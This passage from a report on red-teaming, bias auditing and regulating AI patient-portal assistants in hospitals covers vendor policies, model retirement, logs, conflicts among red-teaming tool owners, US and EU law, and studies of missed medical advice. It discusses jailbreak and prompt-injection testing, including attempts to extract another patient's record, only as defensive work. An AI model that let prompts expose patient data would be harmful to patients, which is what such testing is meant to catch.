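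This means that a portal assistant built on Claude could explain on its own what aspirin does and that pregnant women should ask before taking it. It couldn't tell Maria whether to take aspirin with her blood pressure tablets until a nurse or pharmacist had checked the answer. Similarly, OpenAI's 2024 addendum allows only trained and licensed people to use the model's output in health care. An assistant that gives personal medical advice nobody has checked seems to conflict with both sets of terms. A vendor may have negotiated an exception, and the hospital should ask to see it.

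The *Usage Policy* has comparable rules for insurers. A qualified person must review a recommendation to refuse coverage, but where the law allows, Claude can approve prior authorization without that review for care a clinician has ordered. This difference makes sense for patients because a mistaken refusal can delay their treatment, while the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken approval.

Anthropic calls safety a "shared responsibility" and concedes that its own features are "not failsafe". Sharing responsibility works only if each party knows its part. Some faults also lie outside the AI. Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* reports an example from Jeff Gautney, the chief information officer of Rush University System for Health in Chicago. Rush's AI agent gave patients the wrong clinic hours because the hours published on the website were always two or three days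 old. Clinics emailed changes to the marketing department, which then emailed the company that ran the website. The error looked like a hallucination, but no model developer could have fixed it, and a red team that tested only the model wouldn't have found the cause.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the model version tested, and versions don't last long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model, and the company gives little more than that. On November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 60 days later. The launch announcement for Claude for Healthcare had cited that model's benchmark results as evidence of its abilities.

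Researchers struggle to publish fast enough to keep up with this schedule. When the study by Pan and colleagues appeared in July 2026, Anthropic had already retired both Claude models in it. A hospital that chose one of these models based on such a study would have had to pick another.

Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service have their own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. In 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for generally available models and 30 days before it upgraded a preview version. The customer's setup determines what happens after that period. When Microsoft retired two older versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on October 1, 2026, it upgraded standard deployments automatically, one region at a time, as Private DevOps explains. Deployments with reserved capacity and those with automatic upgrades turned off stopped working.

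For the portal assistant, an outage is safer than an automatic upgrade. Patients would notice an outage, and the hospital could direct them to a phone number. After an automatic upgrade, they would get answers from a model the hospital had never tested, and they would have no way of knowing. A hospital should turn off automatic upgrades if it can, and put the retirement date in somebody's calendar.

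Sixty days is enough for a retest if the hospital already has its test cases and a list of acceptable answers, but not if it must first write the cases. Software can rerun existing cases in a day, which leaves several weeks for clinicians to read the failures. The hospital may also never receive the notice. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, the connection through which other software calls the model. If an application vendor holds that account, the vendor gets the email. The contract should require the vendor to pass on such notices at once, and to hold back any change to the model, system prompt or filter until the hospital has rerun its tests.

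Updates can also break the test. Anthropic's models from version 4.7 on reject a temperature of zero, so an auditor who relied on that setting will have to repeat each question more often.

### Permission to attack

A hospital may need the model developer's permission to run a red team. Anthropic's policy prohibits customers from deliberately bypassing its guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, unless Anthropic has authorized it in advance. Read literally, this could cover much of what garak or Promptfoo does to an assistant built on Claude. Anthropic can restrict or suspend customers it suspects of breaking the policy, and a suspension would stop the test and take the live assistant offline.

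The hospital should get written authorization before the first run, or make its vendor responsible for getting it. Bias audits and tests with ordinary patient questions shouldn't need authorization, since they don't try to defeat any safeguard.

### Logs, incidents and patient data

To find out why Maria got a bad answer, investigators would need her message, the passages that the search software retrieved, the filter's decision, the model version and the final reply. ChatGPT for Healthcare includes audit logs, but with a portal assistant, several companies each hold part of this information. Privacy settings can further limit what is kept. Under OpenAI's 2024 addendum, for example, customers could send patient data through the API only if OpenAI was set up not to store it. That protects patients but leaves the hospital or its vendor with the only copy of the conversation. The contract should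 specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly the hospital can get them.

In *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, Balonis (2026) argues that an American Medical Association framework moves liability for AI towards health systems, and that to defend themselves they will need logs of who or what opened each record. Balonis is the security chief of Kiteworks, a data-security company that stands to gain if hospitals agree. The advice is still sound, although an access log can't show whether the medical answer was right.

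Incident clauses usually have a similar gap. OpenAI's 2024 addendum requires the company to report "promptly" any security incident or improper use of patient data it discovers, but doesn't require it to report that a model has started giving dangerous advice about a drug. John Snow Labs advertises "defined triggers" for incident reports and an analysis of the cause. A buyer should ask whether those triggers include medical errors found by other customers, because a fault in one hospital's assistant will often exist in another's.

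The agreement on patient data, which HIPAA calls a business associate agreement, covers only some of each product's features. Anthropic divides the features of its HIPAA-ready plan into those the agreement covers, those that are available but not covered, and those it turns off. The second group is dangerous because staff may assume they are allowed to enter patient data in those features. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* adds that customers who sign up online can't change the agreement or reverse the decision in their settings.

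OpenAI also changes which functions it lists as suitable for patient data, and it does so by updating a web page. In January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) excluded Codex, the company's coding assistant. By late 2026, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* included it. The agreement still doesn't cover a memory feature that draws on past chats, or tasks that start automatically when something happens in a connected app. Both are off by default, but an administrator can turn them on. A hospital should save a dated copy of the list and check it before enabling anything new.

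Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* points out that customers are responsible for using a "HIPAA-ready" product in a compliant way.

### When one company sells the model, the test and the filter

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. By OpenAI's count, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's testing tools, which OpenAI planned to build into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. A hospital could now get its model, the software to test it and the filter to screen messages all from OpenAI.

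Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using models from several developers may see Promptfoo as biased and switch to "neutral" alternatives such as Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. But Protect AI and SPLX now belong to security companies that sell protection against the faults the tests find, although these owners don't compete with OpenAI in selling general-purpose models.

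Conflicts of this kind are common:

| Testing tool or firm | Owner or developer | What else the company or its parent sells or develops |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI (deal announced March 2026) | Models, health products, a content filter |
| Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat, part of IBM | An AI platform; IBM's Granite models and filters |
| garak | NVIDIA | AI chips, models, NeMo Guardrails |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Security software |
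| SPLX | Zscaler | Security software |
| LangTest | John Snow Labs, with Pacific AI | Medical models |

A company that sells the model gains when the test finds few failures, whereas a company that sells filters gains when it finds many. Buyers should therefore be suspicious of a clean report from a model seller and an alarming one from a filter seller.

The last row of the table needs particular care because John Snow Labs describes its AI as "certified" through its partnership with Pacific AI, and Talby's slides for Pacific AI promote John Snow Labs' models. One chart in the slides shows that doctors preferred those models to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. A certificate from a business partner is weaker evidence than one from an organization with no stake in the result. The company's red-teaming study, in which models it does not explain did well, raises the same doubt.

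Suppliers reply that integration makes the tests better. OpenAI argues that developers find faults earlier when testing is part of the platform they build on, and that the platform can then record what was tested and what changed. Red Hat likewise argues that companies can't just add safety after deployment. Both have a point, because a tester inside the platform can see which tool the model called and which document it read, while an outside tester may see only the final reply. A test that runs automatically after every change is also more useful than a better one that a hospital runs only once.

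In *Red-Teaming Healthcare AI*, Webb argues that clinicians find risks that purely technical teams miss, and recommends including security, legal and customer-service staff as well. The earlier red-teaming results support the claim about clinicians, since reviewers caught replies that were sympathetic but left out an urgent safety step. However, Webb works for Pager Health and reports only that its system showed "strong performance" in detecting emergencies and resisting attacks. Buyers should ask Pager Health for the share of emergencies its system misses, a measure Webb also recommends.

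Expertise and access are good reasons to let a supplier run tests, but not to let it choose all the cases and mark its own answers. A hospital can keep much of the benefit by writing some cases itself and not showing them to the supplier, using a judge model from a different developer, and having its clinicians read a sample of both passes and failures. Open-source tools make this easier. Sacra notes that Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and many others, and anyone can inspect the code of the open version. Inspection won't reveal every bias, though, because much depends on which tests the tool runs by default.

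Independent researchers have examined individual components more than packaged services. Erez and colleagues tested garak's detectors, for example, and Li and colleagues tested four filters. For the packaged health products, most of the evidence comes from the sellers. HCN's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians with New Healthcare-Focused Capabilities* observes that OpenAI described no independent validation in clinical settings when it launched that related product, a version for individual clinicians. The triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues was independent, but it tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer product, so its results don't transfer directly to a workspace for hospital staff.

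Some of the early customers may fill this gap. UCSF Health in San Francisco is piloting the Epic connection, and its chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, told OpenAI that frontline teams were helping to validate it in practice. OpenAI tells hospitals to try the connection on invented records in a test version of Epic before going live. This test shows whether the software can find the right chart, but clinicians have to compare its summaries with the full record to learn whether they leave out something important.

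### What hospital technology chiefs ask for

The technology chiefs who buy these products talk more about control than about test scores. At a conference in Chicago that Lubell covered, Louis Jeansonne of Ochsner Health wanted dedicated committees for governance, trust and compliance, partly because hospital staff who aren't offered an approved tool that works will use unapproved ones, which nobody has tested and no patient-data agreement covers.

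Sunil Dadlani of Atlantic Health advised buyers to start with the problem they want to solve, never with the vendor or its marketing brochure. Dadlani reported that an AI agent that contacts patients before a colonoscopy had cut no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. The figure comes from the hospital that ran the project, with no comparison group mentioned, but it measures a result that matters to patients, unlike a risk score.

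Gautney insisted most strongly on monitoring. Ordinary software either works or doesn't, but AI systems tend to get worse gradually. Gautney wants the managers who use them, as well as the IT department, to watch for this. Rush's monitoring would be automated and would track drift, bias and whether the system works as intended. Gautney also warned against assuming that every technology partner will act responsibly or that regulation will keep pace.

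Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles was an early customer of ChatGPT for Healthcare. Its chief information officer, Craig Kwiatkowski, wants generative AI to be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to Siwicki's *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair*. Few vendors would object to those words, which become useful in a contract only when the hospital attaches a test and a threshold to each, such as the maximum share of emergencies the assistant may miss.

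Smaller hospitals may find that hard. Chris Belmont, interim chief information officer of Tallahassee Memorial HealthCare in Florida, welcomed Epic's new AI tools but told Becker's Hospital Review, "My biggest concern is how we can keep up with it." Tallahassee Memorial had only recently moved to Epic and was waiting for its staff to trust the data before introducing the AI features.

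## What do laws, regulators and accreditors require?

No US federal rule requires a hospital to red-team its patient-portal assistant before patients use it. Most of the rules that apply require reasonable efforts, a notice or a record, and let the hospital choose the tests. Two laws do require specific tests. New York City requires a "bias audit" for hiring tools only, and the EU AI Act requires only developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do "adversarial testing".

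| Rule | Whom it binds | Adversarial testing | Bias audit | Runtime safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 (US) | Providers and insurers with federal health funding | No | Not by name, but they must look for and reduce the risk of discrimination | No |
| HIPAA (US) | Providers, insurers and suppliers that handle their patient data | Not by name, but they must analyze security risks | No | Access controls and activity logs |
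| FDA device law (US) | Makers of medical devices | Security testing, in guidance | No separate duty | Depends on the device |
| AB 3030 (California) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | No | No | AI notice and a route to a human |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Developers and users of decision software | No | No | Notice and human review |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers and employment agencies | No | Yes, every year | No |
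| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Not by name, but systems must resist attacks | Providers must check their data for bias | Human oversight and logs |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Model developers | Yes | No | No |

### Discrimination by decision tools

The nearest thing to a federal bias-audit duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs. One of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines these as any tool or method, automated or not, that supports clinical decision-making, which includes both paper flowcharts and language models used for this purpose.

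The regulation applies to organizations that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), Medicare payments now count as such money, so the regulation covers nearly every US hospital. It doesn't cover a software vendor without HHS funding, so the hospital is responsible for complying even if the vendor built the whole assistant.

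The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits hospitals from using these tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals also have an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those attributes, and they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These last two duties have applied since May 1, 2025.

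The assistant is easy to identify as such a tool if the portal software pastes a patient's age and sex into the model's input, at least when the assistant advises on urgency or treatment. When HHS issued the rule, it said the rule doesn't cover software used only for administrative jobs such as scheduling and billing. The regulation doesn't mention flip rates, ratios or any other test. A counterfactual test is a sensible way to show reasonable efforts, but comparing error rates among real patients might be too.

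The duty to search covers only inputs that measure a protected attribute. The older risk algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs used past costs rather than race, so a hospital could have searched its tools carefully and still missed it. The general ban on discrimination is not limited to such inputs, but what it forbids is now less clear.

In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law from which Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. The change took effect immediately. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people, HHS didn't invite public comment beforehand. HHS now pursues only intentional discrimination under Title VI, though it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence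 of intent. It didn't explain in its announcement how the change affects decision tools under Section 1557. Title VI doesn't cover sex, age or disability, so the change applies most directly to racial gaps.

Suppose a hospital's audit finds that the assistant sends Black patients to the emergency department less often than white patients with the same symptoms. The audit is good evidence of reasonable efforts if the hospital fixes the problem, but if it does nothing, the audit could help show that it knew about the gap and accepted it. A hospital that never looked for such gaps would struggle to show that it had met its duties to identify and mitigate risk, though some lawyers may conclude that not looking is safer.

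In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The rest of the regulations remain in force, including 92.210, which isn't among the affected provisions listed in the official notice (Federal Register, 2026).

Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganizing, which left its enforcement plans unclear. HHS can still order a hospital that has discriminated to remedy the effects, including for former patients.

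### The federal label that disappears on December 28

A hospital can examine a tool more easily if it knows how the developer built it. Since January 2025, federal certification rules have required developers of medical-records software to supply 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools in that software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, the attributes cover who paid for a tool, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and what its known risks are. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

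Both requirements end on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification program, removed them in its HTI-5 rule. The rule cuts 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven more (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

ONC argued that clinicians seldom opened these labels while treating patients, that producing them discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal wanted to keep the labels. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, who need the information before a tool goes live. That argument seems stronger, especially since many decision tools fall outside the FDA's review. HHS has also said that it considers what a developer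 told a hospital when judging whether the hospital made reasonable efforts under Section 1557. From December 28, hospitals will have to ask for that information in their contracts. They should save copies of the existing labels before then.

Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI in prior authorization in six states, shows why such systems should be checked continually. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. They show that Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

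In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. Clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software hadn't, or about 58%. The software may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to people, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But an insurer that kept no record of these approvals couldn't tell whether its software was referring doubtful requests as designed or making mistakes.

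### Patient data under HIPAA

HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic health data, controls on who can open that data, records of activity and periodic evaluations. The rule doesn't mention language models or prompt injection, but a hospital that uses a language model assistant could hardly call its analysis thorough without testing whether one patient can use prompts to make it reveal another's record.

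Testers should use invented patients for this. If they extract a real person's record, the test may become a breach that the hospital has to report.

In January 2025, HHS proposed more explicit testing requirements, including vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests at least every 12 months. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system. It doesn't necessarily include conversations with a language model, so a hospital would have to include the assistant in the test's scope if it wanted the assistant tested.

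HIPAA doesn't cover unequal treatment or bad medical advice. The assistant could give Maria Lopez, the pregnant patient in the earlier example, the wrong answer about aspirin without violating HIPAA, as long as it kept her data secure. The law also generally doesn't apply when people type their symptoms into a consumer chatbot that no provider or insurer supplies.

### When an assistant becomes a medical device

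US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to a health-care professional.
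- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

The third condition matters most for the portal, because a program that drafts advice for a nurse may be exempt, but the same program can't use this exemption if it advises Maria directly. Being ineligible for the exemption doesn't automatically make the program a device. Explaining what aspirin does is general information, while telling Maria whether to take it with her blood pressure tablets is much closer to treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

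The test is what the maker intends, so advertising and design matter as well as disclaimers. A vendor that promotes its assistant as a way to check whether chest pain is an emergency can't settle the question by adding "this is not medical advice" at the bottom of the screen.

If the assistant is a medical device, its maker must have a quality system and, depending on the risk, may need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA guidance recommends penetration testing for connected devices. This tests security, but not whether a patient can push the model into endorsing a dangerous dose by insisting on it.

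The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, making it more lenient toward software that offers a clinician a single recommendation. In August it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper creates no duties, so for now a hospital should ask its vendor for a written explanation of why the assistant is or isn't a device.

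### State laws on notices and decisions

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to assistants like the one in the portal. If a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

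California's AB 3030 requires AI replies to carry a clear notice but doesn't require them to be correct, so a dangerous reply with the notice complies. A second California law, AB 489, prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state dropped all three requirements before the Act took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

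Colorado's new law covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" important decisions, including decisions about health care and insurance. Recommendations count as well as final decisions (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

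A portal assistant that decides which patients get early appointments seems more likely to fall under this law than one that explains a cholesterol result. By January 1, the day the law is due to take effect, the attorney general must adopt rules that clarify the disclosure duties. A Colorado hospital may therefore have very little time to adapt its notices.

The federal government has pressed states to regulate AI less. But only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had done so by June 2026, according to a guide from GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

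States can also act without a law specific to medical AI. In October 2026, several states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice. The suits concern a chatbot that the public uses directly, but a hospital could also have to defend the advice its portal assistant gives.

### Why New York's ratio doesn't fit medical advice

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool each year, and the employer must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. A New York hospital might need such an audit for software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, but not for its portal assistant.

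The hospital also couldn't simply apply the same calculation to medical advice. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men write to the portal about severe abdominal pain. Because of pregnancy complications, 100 of the women need emergency care, compared with 40 of the men. A perfect assistant would send exactly those people to hospital, but its impact ratio would be 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4.

The assistant could reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 by sending 80 men instead of 40, half of whom wouldn't need to go, or by sending only 50 women and leaving another 50 at home despite their emergencies. Either change would make the advice worse. The assistant could also reach a perfect ratio of 1 by sending 100 men and 100 women chosen at random, most of whom wouldn't need to go.

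A large gap between groups in hiring is a reasonable warning sign because employers usually have no legitimate reason to expect one sex or race to be less suitable. Medical need often does differ between groups, so a hospital should instead compare the share of emergencies the assistant misses in each group.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, can classify a medical assistant as high-risk either because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale or because it triages patients in emergency health care, a use the Act explicitly lists.

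The first route is broad under EU medical device law. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The maker must also produce clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale. These rules could well cover an assistant that tells patients whether their headache needs treatment, but normally not one that only books appointments.

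The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, design the system for human oversight, and make it accurate and resistant to attack. The hospital, as the "deployer", must use the system as instructed, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties overlap with all three safeguards, but examining data for bias doesn't test whether the finished assistant treats two patients differently.

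The explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A hospital that builds on such a model can benefit from those tests, but the developer won't have tested the hospital's leaflets, tools and emergency rules.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for emergency triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A month later, it proposed that most of the requirements for medical devices come through device law instead. Buyers in Europe should therefore check any date in a vendor's brochure against the amended Act.

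### Voluntary standards

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit standards group. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It comes closer to a full program than any single US law, but it is voluntary and does not set a pass mark that an assistant must meet.

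CHAI is also working on adversarial threats. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that nearly 100 representatives of health systems, insurers and industry planned to publish security guidance by the end of 2026, including a risk assessment tool and playbooks for defense and attack. The guidance may help hospitals test for data theft, but it would probably help less in testing for missed emergencies.

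The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming. NIST doesn't certify products against the framework, so "NIST-compliant" usually means that a company has assessed itself. GLACIS still considers following the framework sound practice, but notes that it is no longer a legal defense under Colorado's statute.

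None of these documents specifies exactly how much testing a particular use needs. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* offers a way to decide by sorting tasks into three tiers according to how much harm an error could do, whether the decision is reversible, and how much human judgment the task requires. The tier doesn't depend on how sophisticated the model is, so the same output can be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

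The scheme rests on expert judgment because no trials have yet tested language models in intensive care in this way, but its principle works for the portal. The assistant could send directions to the car park with occasional spot checks. A pharmacist could review a summary of a patient's drug history before it goes out. Advice about a new symptom in pregnancy needs the most testing and a nurse available to take over, since Maria may suffer irreversible harm if the assistant misses pre-eclampsia.

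### What the portal's owner would need to show

For a US hospital, the evidence would include at least the following:

| Evidence | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| A list of the assistant's functions and who receives its advice | To decide whether any function makes it a medical device |
| A list of the personal attributes in the model's input | To meet the duty to identify tools under Section 1557 |
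| Bias-test results, with the changes the hospital made afterwards | To show reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination |
| A HIPAA risk analysis, signed data agreements and tests with invented patients | To show that it protects health data |
| Screenshots of the AI notice, and a record that the route to a human works | To comply with California's law and similar ones |
| Records of decisions that people reviewed or reversed | To comply with Colorado's law, and to learn how often the assistant is wrong |
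| The model version and date for every test | To show that the evidence applies to the system in use |

The bias-test file should also include clinicians' reasons, written before the test, for any medically justified differences in advice, such as different aspirin advice for Maria and for a man.

A supplier can provide some of this evidence, but it can't know which fields the hospital pastes from its records, whether staff have completed their training, or whether anyone answers the nurses' queue at night.

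### Can a product "meet" 200 laws?

John Snow Labs claims that its governance framework conforms to more than 200 laws, regulations and standards. Such numbers usually come from a compliance mapping, a chart that links each of a company's controls or tests to the legal provisions it might support. A company with 25 controls that each relate to eight laws would have 200 entries in its chart, so a large number does not mean that each law was examined separately.

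A mapping is useful as an index. For example, a hospital's lawyer looking for evidence about access to patient records can use it to find the right test. It also shows which topics the supplier has considered, but not whether the test was difficult, the product passed, or a regulator would accept the result.

Many of the entries can't be true of a product, because the law applies to the organization using it. Section 1557 requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts, which a model can't make on its behalf. A vendor can supply an impact ratio for a hiring tool, but Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for having a recent audit and publishing the results. Compliance with AB 3030 depends on what the patient sees on the hospital's screen.

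Mappings also go out of date, so a larger total can mean only that nobody has deleted the old entries. A chart from early 2026 might include Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. One from November might count the 31 source attributes, which developers will no longer have to provide after December 28.

A buyer should ask for the chart behind the number and check, for each entry, who the law binds, whether it is in force, and which test result supports the entry. The hospital can then mark the entries that depend on its own staff, settings and patients, and collect the evidence for those itself.

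## Which failures do the tests and guardrails miss?

The severe errors in AI medical advice are mostly omissions, which filters and automated judges struggle to detect. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that counts what an answer leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. The 2026 version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering.

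### A hundred consultations and 12,747 ratings

The cases come from Stanford, where primary care doctors can write to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians picked 100 of these consultations across ten specialties and changed enough details to protect the patients. They also chose ten variants of each case, 1,000 in all, with changes such as an extra item of medical history that shouldn't affect the advice.

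The researchers then listed actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. There were 4,249 actions in total, an average of 42 per case. A panel of 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action. An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score, meaning doing it, or failing to do it, could severely harm the patient.

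The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, always by omission, since it never gives a dangerous instruction. Even the worst model was safer than that. But no advice is a weak baseline, because a patient without AI usually gets a doctor's advice.

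These percentages don't predict injuries. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which an adviser might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor. General models also did better when the prompt asked for a complete answer, so a better instruction can fix part of the problem. The same prompt made the clinical tools do worse, probably because they already had carefully written instructions.

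The questions also came from doctors, who may notice a missing step. A patient using the portal is less likely to.

### Why a filter can't see missing advice

One case concerned a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to limit the reaction. A filter could catch Gemini's advice because the risky instruction appears in the text. If Gemini had advised canceling the dose but omitted the referral, the filter would have had nothing to flag because every sentence would have been sound.

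Maria Lopez, the pregnant patient who asked the portal assistant about aspirin, could get a reply that explains aspirin correctly but ignores her headache. That reply would still pass a grounding check.

Automated judges also often miss omissions, even when they are given the source material. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check AI-written notes against the transcript of the consultation. The study used pairs of notes that differed by one fact and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note a lower score, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

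Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't help much. Two designs with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes had a gap, it would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 56 complete notes.

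Fox works for Composo, which runs judges of this kind, although the results don't make such judges look good. The eight designs ran without step-by-step reasoning, to keep costs realistic, so a more expensive setup might do better.

Filtering portal replies is harder than what these judges do, because the advice Maria needs isn't in any transcript and has to come from medical knowledge. Clinicians could write rules for required content, for instance that any reply to a pregnant patient with a bad headache must tell her to get her blood pressure checked urgently. Software could then detect when that advice is missing, but only in situations the clinicians have thought of.

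### What doctors do with good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 US physicians in internal, family, emergency and general medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases. They could use the internet and reference works but no AI for two cases, could also chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. The same software graded the physicians' plans and the models' answers.

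Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. Some doctors with access didn't use the AI, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

The chat transcripts show that much of the benefit was lost because doctors often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. The doctors also had good ideas that GPT-5.4 had not raised. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the advice GPT-5.4 gave in their chats.

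That combined score is hypothetical. A doctor may have left out a suggestion because it was unsuitable for the patient or seemed too obvious to write down, and the grading can't distinguish these reasons from an oversight. The comparison between doctors who used AI and those who didn't is also weaker than the randomized one, since the groups may have differed in skill or in the cases they found hard.

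A test of GPT-5.4 alone would have missed all of this. Such a test gives the model the full case with a fixed prompt and grades the whole reply. In practice, the doctor decides what to ask and which parts of the answer to keep, so good advice can get lost at either point. If nurses at the hospital edit the portal assistant's drafts, the hospital should grade both the draft and the message the patient receives.

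### The model and the product

Even without a doctor in between, the product people use differs from the underlying model because the vendor adds its own instructions, search software, filters and screen design. Most published tests send questions through the model's API, which bypasses these additions.

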